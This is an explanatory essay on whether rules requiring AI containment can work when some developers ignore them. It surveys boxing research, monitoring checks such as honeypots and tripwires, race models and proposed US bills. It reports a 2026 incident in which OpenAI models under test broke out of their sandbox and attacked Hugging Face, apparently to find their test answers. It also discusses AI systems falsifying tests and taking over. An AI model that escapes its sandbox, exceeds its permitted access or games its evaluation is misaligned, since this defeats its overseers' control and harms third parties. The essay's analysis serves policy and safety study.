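# Can rules on keeping AI in a box work when not all developers comply?

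## What is keeping an AI in a box, and what would a rule requiring it say?

AI containment is the practice of running an artificial intelligence system so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators allow. It is also called boxing or confinement, and Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) use the three terms interchangeably in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. A containment rule, which could be a law, a treaty or a binding standard, would require developers to contain certain systems until somebody has shown them to be safe. The oldest objection to such a rule is that it protects nobody from a developer who ignores it. The strength of that objection depends partly on what the rule requires and what counts as ignoring it.

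Suppose a company has just trained a model and wants to know how good it is at breaking into other computers. Staff copy the model onto a machine with no network cable or wireless card, and an engineer carries in the test problems on a drive. The model's answers appear on a screen, and people read them before acting on them. If an answer contains a program, a reviewer checks it before anyone runs it on a connected computer. This box has two openings, the drive and the screen, and the staff watch both. A cheaper option is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that can run on ordinary networked hardware and relies on software to keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside.

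The staff copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, onto that machine. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, so boxing one copy does not contain a second copy somewhere else. Training and running models also takes compute, meaning computing power and the chips that supply it. Frontier developers are the organisations that build models at or near the highest current level of ability.

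Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before public release and sometimes without one. It matters for containment because a model can be running on the company's network before any customer has seen it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft federal act that, much like recent state laws, would require large frontier developers to set up confidential reporting of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

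### Where the idea comes from

Computer security researchers were working on a "confinement problem", roughly how to stop a program from leaking information, well before anyone applied the phrase to AI. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers raised a larger version of it. He considered whether people could let the "singularity", a hypothetical runaway in which machines design ever more capable machines, happen inside a virtual world from which nothing leaks out. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of ways to handle AI that matches people across most tasks, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) report the difficulty he ran into. Observing such a world lets information out, so nobody can observe a perfectly sealed one, and a system that nobody can observe is useless.

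Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defined the problem as restricting a system to a confined environment from which it cannot communicate without authorisation. Operators therefore have to decide what to let out of the box. Yampolskiy ranked the possible channels from unrestricted conversation down to none, and favoured an intermediate level that allows only "safe questions", which a person could in principle answer without the machine's help. For example, a researcher with two candidate cures for cancer might ask which to pursue first. Yampolskiy argued that the machine only speeds things up in this case, since the researcher could have found the better treatment alone. This seems a little optimistic, because a system that sets the order of research also has some influence over what people learn and when, but Yampolskiy hoped only that the protocol might delay the harm.

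In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an "oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, and found that even this was hard to control. Sotala and Yampolskiy list some of the checks the paper proposed. Operators could test the oracle's truthfulness by mixing in questions whose answers they already know. They could also leave "honeypots", tempting resources in places the system must not go, or give the same problem to several different systems and treat disagreement as a possible sign of deception.

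In 2015 Sotala and Yampolskiy described a near-consensus that outside constraints may buy time with less advanced systems but are useless against a truly superintelligent one. They still wanted cheap, ready-made containment software, because a team that unexpectedly built a powerful system might have spent little on security. They worried, though, that such a team would run the software and feel it had done its duty. The 2017 guidelines by Babcock and colleagues are largely an attempt to specify that kind of software. They call for several dissimilar barriers, so that a flaw in one does not let the AI out, and for tripwires that shut the system down when something looks wrong.

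Most of this work considers one team with one machine, but a regulator has to deal with many developers. Two remarks in it do address that situation. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that an uncontained system can serve its creators better than a contained one, which makes it less likely that all developers will contain theirs. Babcock and colleagues expect that in a competitive race, developers who used the strictest forms of containment would fall behind.

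### How containment differs from alignment and from a ban

Alignment is the effort to give a system good aims. Babcock and colleagues mention two branches: value learning, in which the system learns what people care about and furthers it, and corrigibility, in which the system helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist. A system that did both would not need a box. The researchers think developers are very unlikely to achieve this on the first try, so they treat containment as a tool for testing and development rather than a lasting solution. Compliance with a containment rule therefore depends on how secure the box is, regardless of whether the model's aims are good or bad.

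Other proposals would stop people from building the system at all. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Sotala and Yampolskiy call this family of ideas relinquishment and do not think it viable, since they know of no general, multi-use technology that people have given up for good. A containment rule should be easier to accept, because it lets the developer build the model, study it and perhaps get some use out of it. But the weights would then exist, a working prototype would be likely to attract spies, and a change of management could be enough to let the system out.

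### The five choices in a containment rule

A containment rule has to specify which systems it covers, which developers it binds, how much isolation it requires, what evidence permits release, and who checks compliance. An instruction to "contain dangerous AI until it is safe" would be too vague to obey.

One common way to define which systems a rule covers is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the rule applies. This is convenient because developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object that such criteria go out of date quickly, and that a modern system's risks come increasingly from the software around the model and the compute used to run it, as well as from the model itself. The objection has some force for containment in particular,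 because the same weights may be fairly harmless in a chat window and much less so once someone attaches tools for writing and running code. The drafter also has to specify when the duty to contain a system begins. If it begins at public release, it doesn't cover testing and internal deployment, when a box would be most useful.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate large companies than models, as American law does in insurance and financial services, where risky products also change fast. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed a partly similar approach to Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), its framework would cover a developer of very large models only if the company's yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Such thresholds spare small firms a burden they could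 not carry, but they work only if dangerous systems come from rich companies, which will be true only while such systems are expensive to build.

How much isolation to demand depends partly on cost, and Babcock and colleagues sort the options into three levels on that basis. Light containment, such as firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes, is cheap and convenient enough for almost any team. Medium containment adds real overhead but keeps costs within the same order of magnitude. It might use specialised hardware, an external supervisor that watches in real time, or a way to stop the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment is for a system that might find any exploit that is theoretically possible. The operators might take only a few yes-or-no answers from the system and shuffle them before anyone reads them, or they might run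 it as a homomorphically encrypted computation, which processes data without decrypting it. A rule that doesn't specify a level would let developers choose light containment.

Most people think first of an air gap, the physical disconnection in the example of the locked-down test machine. After models under test at OpenAI broke into outside companies' systems in 2026, security experts told Alspach that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the models with the strongest hacking abilities, and that air-gapped testing may be essential (*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*). Babcock and colleagues had already pointed out that disconnecting the machine does not protect the tests themselves, the monitoring systems or the hardware from a model that tampers with them. So a rule that required only an air gap would still leave the developer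 unsure whether to believe the test results.

That uncertainty also affects the evidence required for release, which is probably the hardest part of the rule to write. A standard like "shown to be safe" works only if there is a test that a dangerous system would fail, and Babcock and colleagues expect an unsafe system to have a motive for falsifying tests so that researchers think it safe. If no test is conclusive, much depends on who bears the burden of proof. A strict containment rule puts it on the developer, so the system stays in the box until someone makes the case for letting it out.

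American bills differ widely on this. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* covers a 2025 Senate bill that would make government testing compulsory, back it with a ban on deployment, and direct the Department of Energy to develop "containment protocols". King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* analyses another bill, under which developers would make their weights available to the National Security Agency for testing but could release a model before the tests finished. Anthropic's draft puts the burden on the government. According to Baker Botts, officials could block a model only over a foreseeable risk that it would soon do more than $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure over 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its escape from its developer's control. None of the incidents that the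 leading laboratories have recently disclosed did harm on that scale.

The bills also differ on who should check the models. The Senate bill assigns this to the Energy Department, whose testers would attack each model to find its weaknesses and would bring in independent assessors where feasible. Anthropic's draft relies on outside evaluators who register with the Department of Commerce and must report an imminent risk within 72 hours. According to Tom's Hardware, the developer may pay these evaluators as long as the payment does not affect their independence, which would be difficult to enforce. Only the Commerce Department could then act, and only by asking a federal judge to halt the model. The National Security Agency would have the most direct access of any of these checkers because it would have the weights, but this can also mean another copy of them to guard.

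### Five kinds of non-compliance

Non-compliance, taken broadly, is any case in which a dangerous system runs without the containment the rule intends. A system can end up outside the box in five ways, and two of them, exemption and location, are legal.

1. Exemption. The rule does not apply to the developer. Under the thresholds in Anthropic's framework, a company that earned $400 million a year from AI and spent $900 million on AI research could train a model as capable as anyone's and owe nothing.

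2. Location. The developer is outside the jurisdiction. An act of Congress does not ordinarily bind a laboratory in Shanghai, and a treaty does not bind a holdout, a country or developer that refuses to join. Developers can also relocate: Sotala and Yampolskiy cite an argument that outlawing a technology only makes it move to other countries.

3. Refusal. The rule applies, and the developer says openly that it will not comply. A company might announce that it will release an untested model and pay the fine. Under the Senate bill that would cost at least $1 million a day, or about $365 million a year, which Biometric Update considers enough to hurt even the largest companies. A much smaller fine could come to look like a licence fee.

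4. Concealment. The developer claims to comply and does not. Suppose a company shows inspectors a sealed test machine while a second copy of the same weights is helping its engineers on the office network. Internal deployment makes this easier to hide, because no customer ever handles the second copy.

5. Failure. The developer tries to contain the system, and the system gets out. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models, one of them unreleased, in a sandbox that supposedly had no direct internet access. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, recount what followed. Around 9 July the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the sandbox, then worked their way through OpenAI's systems to the open internet. From 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, the leading online repository of AI models, apparently to find the answers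 to their test. Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July, more than a week after it began. The company was already using a sandbox, so a rule that merely required one would not have prevented any of this.

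## Why would it matter if one developer broke the rule?

OpenAI was at least trying to contain its models in July 2026. The usual objection to a containment rule concerns a developer who doesn't try, and it goes roughly like this:

1. An uncontained AI system could do harm on a worldwide scale.
2. Containing one system does not protect anyone from a different system.
3. At least one developer who can build such a system will not comply.
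4. Therefore a containment rule fails, however faithfully everyone else follows it.

In their 2015 survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that making some advanced systems safe is not enough, a point they say is frequently forgotten. They write that any proposal also needs a way to make most or perhaps nearly all such systems safe, or to stop the rest from doing considerable damage. They warn that a single nation's refusal to cooperate with international regulation might lead to catastrophe. They still generally favour regulation, because they consider an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes.

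Eliezer Yudkowsky is much gloomier in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He argues that powerful chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. He expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer can. In his view, even if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay the disaster, unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. He also argues that building systems that are safe because they are limited doesn't solve the problem. His example is a sponge, which is very safe, but building one would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

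A treaty that bound every developer now at the frontier would largely address Sotala and Yampolskiy's worry, but not Yudkowsky's, because he expects the number of capable developers to keep growing after those developers have signed.

### Ten developers, one violator

Invented numbers can illustrate how much one violator matters. Suppose ten developers can each build a dangerous system. Each has a 1% chance per year of a catastrophic escape if it contains its models, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Suppose also that an escape at one developer doesn't change the chance of an escape at another.

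A year is safe only if all ten boxes hold. If all ten developers comply, the probability of that is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, so the yearly risk is 9.6%. If one developer breaks the rule, the probability of a safe year is 0.8 × 0.99⁹ and the risk rises to 26.9%. If nobody complies, the risk is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89.3%.

| Developers breaking the rule | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years | Average wait for the first catastrophe |
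|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 63% | 10.5 years |
| 1 | 26.9% | 96% | 3.7 years |
| 2 | 40.9% | 99.5% | 2.4 years |
| 5 | 68.8% | over 99.9% | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 89.3% | over 99.9% | 1.1 years |

One violator nearly triples the yearly risk, to 26.9%. That developer alone poses more than twice the 8.6% combined risk of the other nine. Compliance by those nine still greatly reduces the total risk, which would be 89.3% if no developer complied.

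If one developer breaks the rule, it still achieves 78% of the risk reduction of full compliance over one year, but only 12% over ten years, because the violator could cause a catastrophe in any of those years. People who disagree about partial compliance may therefore mainly disagree about how long the rule has to last.

The last column bears on Yudkowsky's claim that restraint only buys time. With one violator the average wait is under four years, compared with about one year if nobody complies. Yudkowsky accepts that this sort of delay has some value. In a preface to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the transcript of a September 2021 chat, he writes that it is better for the world to end a year later than immediately. But when a participant suggested stirring up public fear to slow research down, he asked what the delay would be for if everybody died at the end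 anyway. The value of delay seems to depend mainly on whether researchers can use the extra years to make AI safe. If they can, a rule that some developers break could still be very valuable, but otherwise even a fairly well-kept rule only postpones the same outcome.

Even with perfect compliance (the top row), the ten-year risk is 63%, because ten developers over ten years amount to a hundred chances for a box to fail. To bring that risk below 10%, each developer's yearly chance of a catastrophic escape would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) similarly argues, without calculating the risk, that even prevention that is around 99% reliable is unlikely to guarantee full containment.

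### Could one escape do worldwide harm?

The example assumes that an escape can be catastrophic at all, and several other things have to go wrong before it is. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, set these out as a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to show how separate failures combine into an accident. Their accident is a superintelligent system that seizes control from humanity and then causes a global catastrophe. For that to happen, six conditions must all hold:

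- AI can in fact improve itself to the point of superintelligence.
- Somebody builds a system that is able to start the process.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the system safe goals.
- The system does not arrive at safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Containment of the finished superintelligence can fail because the developer uses none or because the system escapes. The consequences for the rest of the world are the same either way. Barrett and Baum do not put probabilities on any of this because they consider many of the quantities too uncertain. The 20% in the example therefore stands in for several unknowns multiplied together, and anyone who thinks safe goals are easy to achieve would use a much smaller number.

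There is fairly broad agreement that the danger is real. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or an equivalent intangible harm, so it included events far less severe than human extinction. A box could plausibly reduce only some of the 24 risks, those that involve the AI system itself, such as dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and misalignment.

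Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disputes much of *AGI Ruin*, agrees with this part of it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that there is a good chance advanced AI will deliberately and permanently take power away from people. But he is predicting what future systems will do, and the OpenAI models that got out in July 2026 did nothing close to worldwide harm. The premise is reasonable for systems much more capable than those, but weaker as a claim about every model that a containment rule might cover today.

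### Does one developer's box protect anyone else?

In *The second system problem*, the blogger Dynomight tells a story in which a careful person solves the extremely hard problem of building an AI that would never hurt anyone. A neighbour sees how good it is and builds one too, but carelessly, and everyone dies. Knowing how to build a safe system doesn't stop somebody else from building an unsafe one, and Dynomight suspects that stopping them might be the harder problem.

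The same reasoning applies to company policies. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examines OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks from its own models. It concludes that even if OpenAI dealt with all of those risks, other developers might still deploy dangerous capabilities.

Theft is one important exception. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky imagined DeepMind building the first dangerous system and others following within a year or two, partly because intelligence agencies would steal copies of the code from the company and from each other. Weights on a machine with no network connection are harder to steal. If some would-be violators can get a dangerous system only by stealing the leader's, the leader's box does protect people from them, because it reduces the number of capable violators.

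This protection covers only the weights. Researchers at a company that contains its model can still publish how they built it, or talk about it with friends who work elsewhere, which is one of the leaks Yudkowsky worried about. He wanted laboratories to let their staff keep discoveries secret without damaging their careers. A containment rule would not normally require that, so a competitor with enough compute could rebuild the system from published methods without access to the original.

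### Will some capable developer fail to comply?

A violation becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance of at least one violator is 40% with ten developers, 64% with twenty and 92% with fifty. In the chat, Yudkowsky predicted that even if the first three groups to build a dangerous system kept it within safe limits, the fourth would not. The percentages are only illustrative, but having few developers seems to help a containment rule as much as good behaviour does.

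The objection also depends on what counts as non-compliance. If exemptions and accidental escapes count as well as defiance, there will almost certainly be some non-compliance, and the OpenAI escape is already an example. But then much of the objection is to careless drafting and poor engineering, which governments and developers can improve. If only deliberate refusal or concealment counts, the objection relies on a prediction that some developer will choose to break the rule. Developers may have strong commercial and military reasons to do so, but that doesn't make it certain that one will.

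Sotala and Yampolskiy note that countries have found it very hard to cooperate on nuclear disarmament and climate change, but that many technologies have been successfully regulated internationally. They also note that a country which limited its own AI research might give others a reason to speed up. The objection starts from the fact that AI risks are global. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the same fact as a reason to form coalitions, because single companies and countries are usually less able to deal with such risks. It adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers failed to use them because incentives and accountability were weak.

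### Which harms does the worst developer determine?

The objection is much stronger for some harms than for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies three categories from the economics of public goods. A public good, such as a stable climate, benefits everyone, and no one can be excluded from it.

In a "weakest link" problem, safety depends on the most vulnerable place. Disease control is the standard comparison, because an outbreak in one country can spread to all the others. Blomquist and colleagues say that unsafe AI development in any location could also create risks for everyone. An AI that could copy itself across the internet and resist removal would fit this description. In the purest case, the worst developer alone determines how much harm occurs, so nine careful developers prevent no harm if a tenth is reckless.

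"Aggregate effort" problems depend on what everyone does in total. Ordinary cybercrime committed with AI's help is probably closer to this. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each developer's models cause $1 billion of damage a year when contained and $20 billion when not. The total is $10 billion if all ten comply, $29 billion if one doesn't and $200 billion if none do. One violator leaves 90% of the benefit of full compliance intact. That share stays the same over ten years because this kind of damage accumulates and no single event is decisive, so the objection has very little force here.

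Blomquist and colleagues use "single best shot" for breakthroughs that help everyone once somebody has made them, such as a new method for proving that software is safe. Similarly, only the most capable system can cause some harms. It might be the only one able to break into a well-defended power grid, for example. The other nine developers' behaviour then hardly matters, and the yearly risk is 1% if the leader complies and 20% if it does not. Over ten years, that comes to 9.6% or 89.3%. A rule that bound only the leader would work nearly as well as one that bound everybody, as long as the leader stayed in front.

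### Weak violators and shared flaws

A violator with a weaker model is less dangerous in the other cases too. If the lone violator's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is 2%, because its system can't do very much, the total risk is 10.5%, barely above the 9.6% under full compliance. A rule can therefore still work when a fair number of small or less advanced developers ignore it.

Yudkowsky replies that weak developers do not stay weak. If the violator's system is harmless for two years and then becomes as dangerous as an uncontained frontier model, the ten-year risk falls only from 96% to 93%. The first two years are much safer, which could be valuable if governments use them to make the violator comply, but the lag does not solve the problem by itself.

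The assumption that the boxes fail independently may also be wrong. Developers might all use the same sandbox software, and one flaw would then open every box at once. In the extreme case, where the ten boxes always hold or fail together, the yearly chance that any system gets out under full compliance is just 1%. A single violator raises that to 20.8%. Shared flaws therefore make the violator matter much more in relative terms. They also make escapes under full compliance rarer but far worse, because all ten systems would get out together.

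One developer's noncompliance can also lead others to stop complying. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals allow a developer to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous capability threshold without them. If one violation led two more developers to stop complying, the yearly risk in the original example would rise from 26.9% to 52.3%.

An incident in one year could instead make later years safer. According to Mengesha, many researchers expect that strict and expensive measures will become politically possible only after harmful incidents or near misses. If an early, limited escape frightened everyone into building better boxes, the ten-year figures in the table would be too high.

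### Can everyone else defend themselves?

So far we have counted every escape as a catastrophe. Suppose defenders stop nine out of ten escapes before they become catastrophic. With one violator, the yearly risk falls from 26.9% to 2.9%, and the ten-year risk falls from 96% to 25%, well below the 63% for full compliance without defences. If defences this good are achievable, they could reduce the risk more than catching the last violator would.

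Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's models, which is some evidence that defence can work, but a more capable system with a worse goal would be harder to stop.

Dynomight is pessimistic about those harder cases, and explains why with a thought experiment in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. People could limit the damage by abandoning their cities. At the average population density of the continental United States, the zone of heavy damage from the largest American warhead would contain only about 1,200 people. But a much more intelligent adversary, unlike a bomb, could adapt to people spreading out. If they split into isolated groups to survive an engineered virus, it might arrange for birds to carry the virus between them.

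The other option is to have AI systems defend against other AI systems, which Barrett and Baum call AI enforcement. They say it works only if the enforcing systems are able and motivated to stop the others. Sotala and Yampolskiy think a community of systems policing one another might catch a single system that misbehaves, but would not help if most of them had the same flaw.

Dynomight points out that a guardian AI in a box with restricted access to the world can't stop somebody else's unboxed AI from stealing nuclear launch codes. A strict rule would confine the law-abiding developers' best systems but not the violator's, so it could weaken the defenders just when they needed help. This drawback is serious but limited, because a boxed model can still find software flaws for people to repair, and a sensible rule would let developers release defensive systems they had shown to be safe.

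Some of the preparation needs no advanced AI. Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what everyone should do when it fails, and proposes a public registry of response plans. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan in advance for how they would respond in specified scenarios and what would trigger that response. One scenario might be a model that has copied itself out of a laboratory but has not managed to improve itself. Developers could forfeit a bond if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. The registry would depend on developers filing honest plans, and a developer secretly breaking the containment rule would have little reason to file one. Cloud companies and infrastructure operators could still prepare without that developer's help.

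## Why would a developer break the rule?

A contained model can do less work, so it brings in less money. According to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*, Anthropic's sales reached $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $127 million a day. Much of the growth came from businesses that use its Claude models to write software and handle office work. A strictly contained model could do few of those jobs, because they require it to open a customer's files, run programs and often send messages. The Senate bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day is less than 1% of Anthropic's daily sales.

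Containment also takes time, and new models bring in most of the money. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that models less than six months old earned more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by only about four months on average. If Anthropic alone kept each new model in a box for six months, customers might be able to download something better by the time it came out. If every developer waited six months, customers would have nothing newer to switch to, and Anthropic would lose much less revenue.

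A developer also has to keep paying its bills while it waits. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and it owes many of these payments no matter how little it uses.

A developer that boxes a model also loses the model's help with research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger TheZvi concludes from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A model on a sealed test machine can't help much with that work. Developers would probably be most tempted to break a containment rule in order to use a model internally.

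### Is a boxed AI useless?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the question *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that developers won't keep the AI in a box, and that it wouldn't work if they did.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that anyone could stop an AI from affecting the world by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete. That AI would be safe but useless. Developers want AI to cure cancer or invent new technology, and providing instructions for a new technology is already a powerful way of affecting the world. Suppose the AI may talk only to Alice, who carries out its plans. If she has to take many steps she doesn't understand, the AI is in effect acting through her. If one company kept its AI too constrained to do any of this, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a more reckless developer's AI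 would gain control of the future.

One reply is that much useful work needs only a narrow channel. A mathematical proof may be far too long for anyone to read, but a small, trusted program can check every line of it, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. Engineers can likewise test each item in a list of software flaws. Sotala and Yampolskiy counted confinement and question-answering oracles among the most promising proposals for the medium term. The reply works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. It doesn't help Alice much, because she has no such check on a machine she doesn't understand.

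Boxing an AI also limits what a company can earn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI with access to email and the web can make more money, and Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a strong economic incentive to replace workers wherever AI can do so affordably. Most office work is nothing like a proof. A boxed AI would probably still have some use, but it would be much less profitable, which is enough to tempt a developer to break the rule.

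### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how much safety developers might give up to get ahead. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

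A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, and skill matters more when μ is higher. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point, which is a large advantage if μ is 0.5 but a small one if μ is 20.

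Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own. The calculation is simplest if nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
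- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now riskier by ε, so it loses ε/*n*.

The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), which makes the chance of disaster 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, no team benefits from cutting safety, so every team chooses total safety.

The model doesn't include a regulator, but the same calculation can show who would break a rule that required total safety. If all the other teams obey, a team gains by cheating slightly whenever *e*/μ is greater than 1/*n*. With ten teams and μ = 2, any enmity above 0.2 is enough, so even a team that only slightly minds losing can gain by cheating.

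The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% | 65% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 1 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With μ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

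Greater enmity also increases the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams build trust, share discoveries or merge.

They were more surprised to find that the teams are safest when nobody knows anything about capabilities. Suppose instead everyone knows that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by an amount Δ. To catch up, the runner-up would have to accept a safety level lower than the leader's by Δ. It would rather lose than do this as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so the leader chooses that level. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes a 50% risk of disaster. A leader who is far enough ahead takes no risk.

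AI companies today are probably closest to this last case, because they publish their test results and can try each other's products. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with building trust, so it doesn't follow that companies should become more secretive. The harmful information in their model is also about capability. The model doesn't cover inspectors' reports on each team's precautions.

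The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, so it fits harms that only the most capable system could cause. It assumes that the teams choose once and all know the odds exactly. The bottom half of the table further assumes that each team would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which seems extreme for two companies in the same city.

### When is it better to wait?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks people may be overstating how hard the AI race is to stop. In a 2026 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he questions the common comparison of the race to a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect, although both would prefer that neither did. He thinks AI development could be more like a stag hunt, in which hunters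 can catch a stag only by working together. Each hunter does best to join in if the others will, and to chase a hare alone if they won't.

In his example, two countries could each rush to build superintelligence. One country thinks the risk of human extinction is 50% if it builds it first and 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, the risk is 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between what the two countries want. Each country might believe that it is the safer one, though they can't both be right.

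In an illustrative version of the game, a country values extinction at 0, a world order it leads at 1, and one its rival leads at *x*, which is between 0 and 1. It values the shared order at (1 + *x*)/2, midway between the order it leads and the one its rival leads.

If the rival waits, waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + *x*)/2 and rushing is worth 0.5. Waiting is better when *x* is above about 0.11, so a country should wait unless it thinks a world led by its rival is worth less than about a ninth of a world led by itself.

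If the rival rushes, waiting is worth only 0.4*x*. Suppose that two countries that both rush are equally likely to finish first. Rushing is then worth 0.25 + 0.2*x*, which is always more than waiting. With *x* at 0.5, a country's payoffs are:

| | The rival waits | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The country waits | 0.675 | 0.2 |
| The country rushes | 0.5 | 0.35 |

If both countries wait, neither gains by changing course alone, and the same is true if both rush. So either situation can last, though both countries are much better off waiting. If *x* is below 0.11, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Since *x* equals 1 − *e* in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where *e* is enmity, the game remains a stag hunt as long as *e* is below about 0.89.

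A country can't be certain that its rival is waiting. With *x* at 0.5, waiting is the better bet if the chance that the rival is waiting is above 46%. With *x* at 0.2, that chance has to be above 84%. Carlsmith warns that expecting defection can be self-fulfilling, and that could happen here. Two countries with *x* at 0.5 would both like to wait, but they will race if each thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other is waiting.

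A lot also depends on waiting reducing the risk to 10%. If the risk fell only to 30%, *x* would have to be above 0.43. If it stayed at 50%, no country that preferred its own order would wait. A containment rule is therefore easier to keep when researchers have a good idea of how to use the extra time to reduce the risk.

Carlsmith adds the serious caveat that some actors don't believe in the risk. A leader might put the chance of extinction at 1% whatever anybody does. For this leader, rushing while the rival waits is worth 0.99 and waiting is worth 0.99 × (1 + *x*)/2, so rushing is better at any *x* below 1. If this leader also expected to win the race, they wouldn't want an agreement for everyone to slow down either. Penalties would have to deter this leader the way fear of extinction deters others.

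Carlsmith is more hopeful about companies in a single country than about rival countries, because a government can regulate all of those companies, while no comparable authority exists above governments.

### What have developers said they will do?

The leading companies' public safety policies suggest that they would be careful if their competitors were. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to say that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that this condition drew criticism. The framework is still in use, and OpenAI has since called it the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

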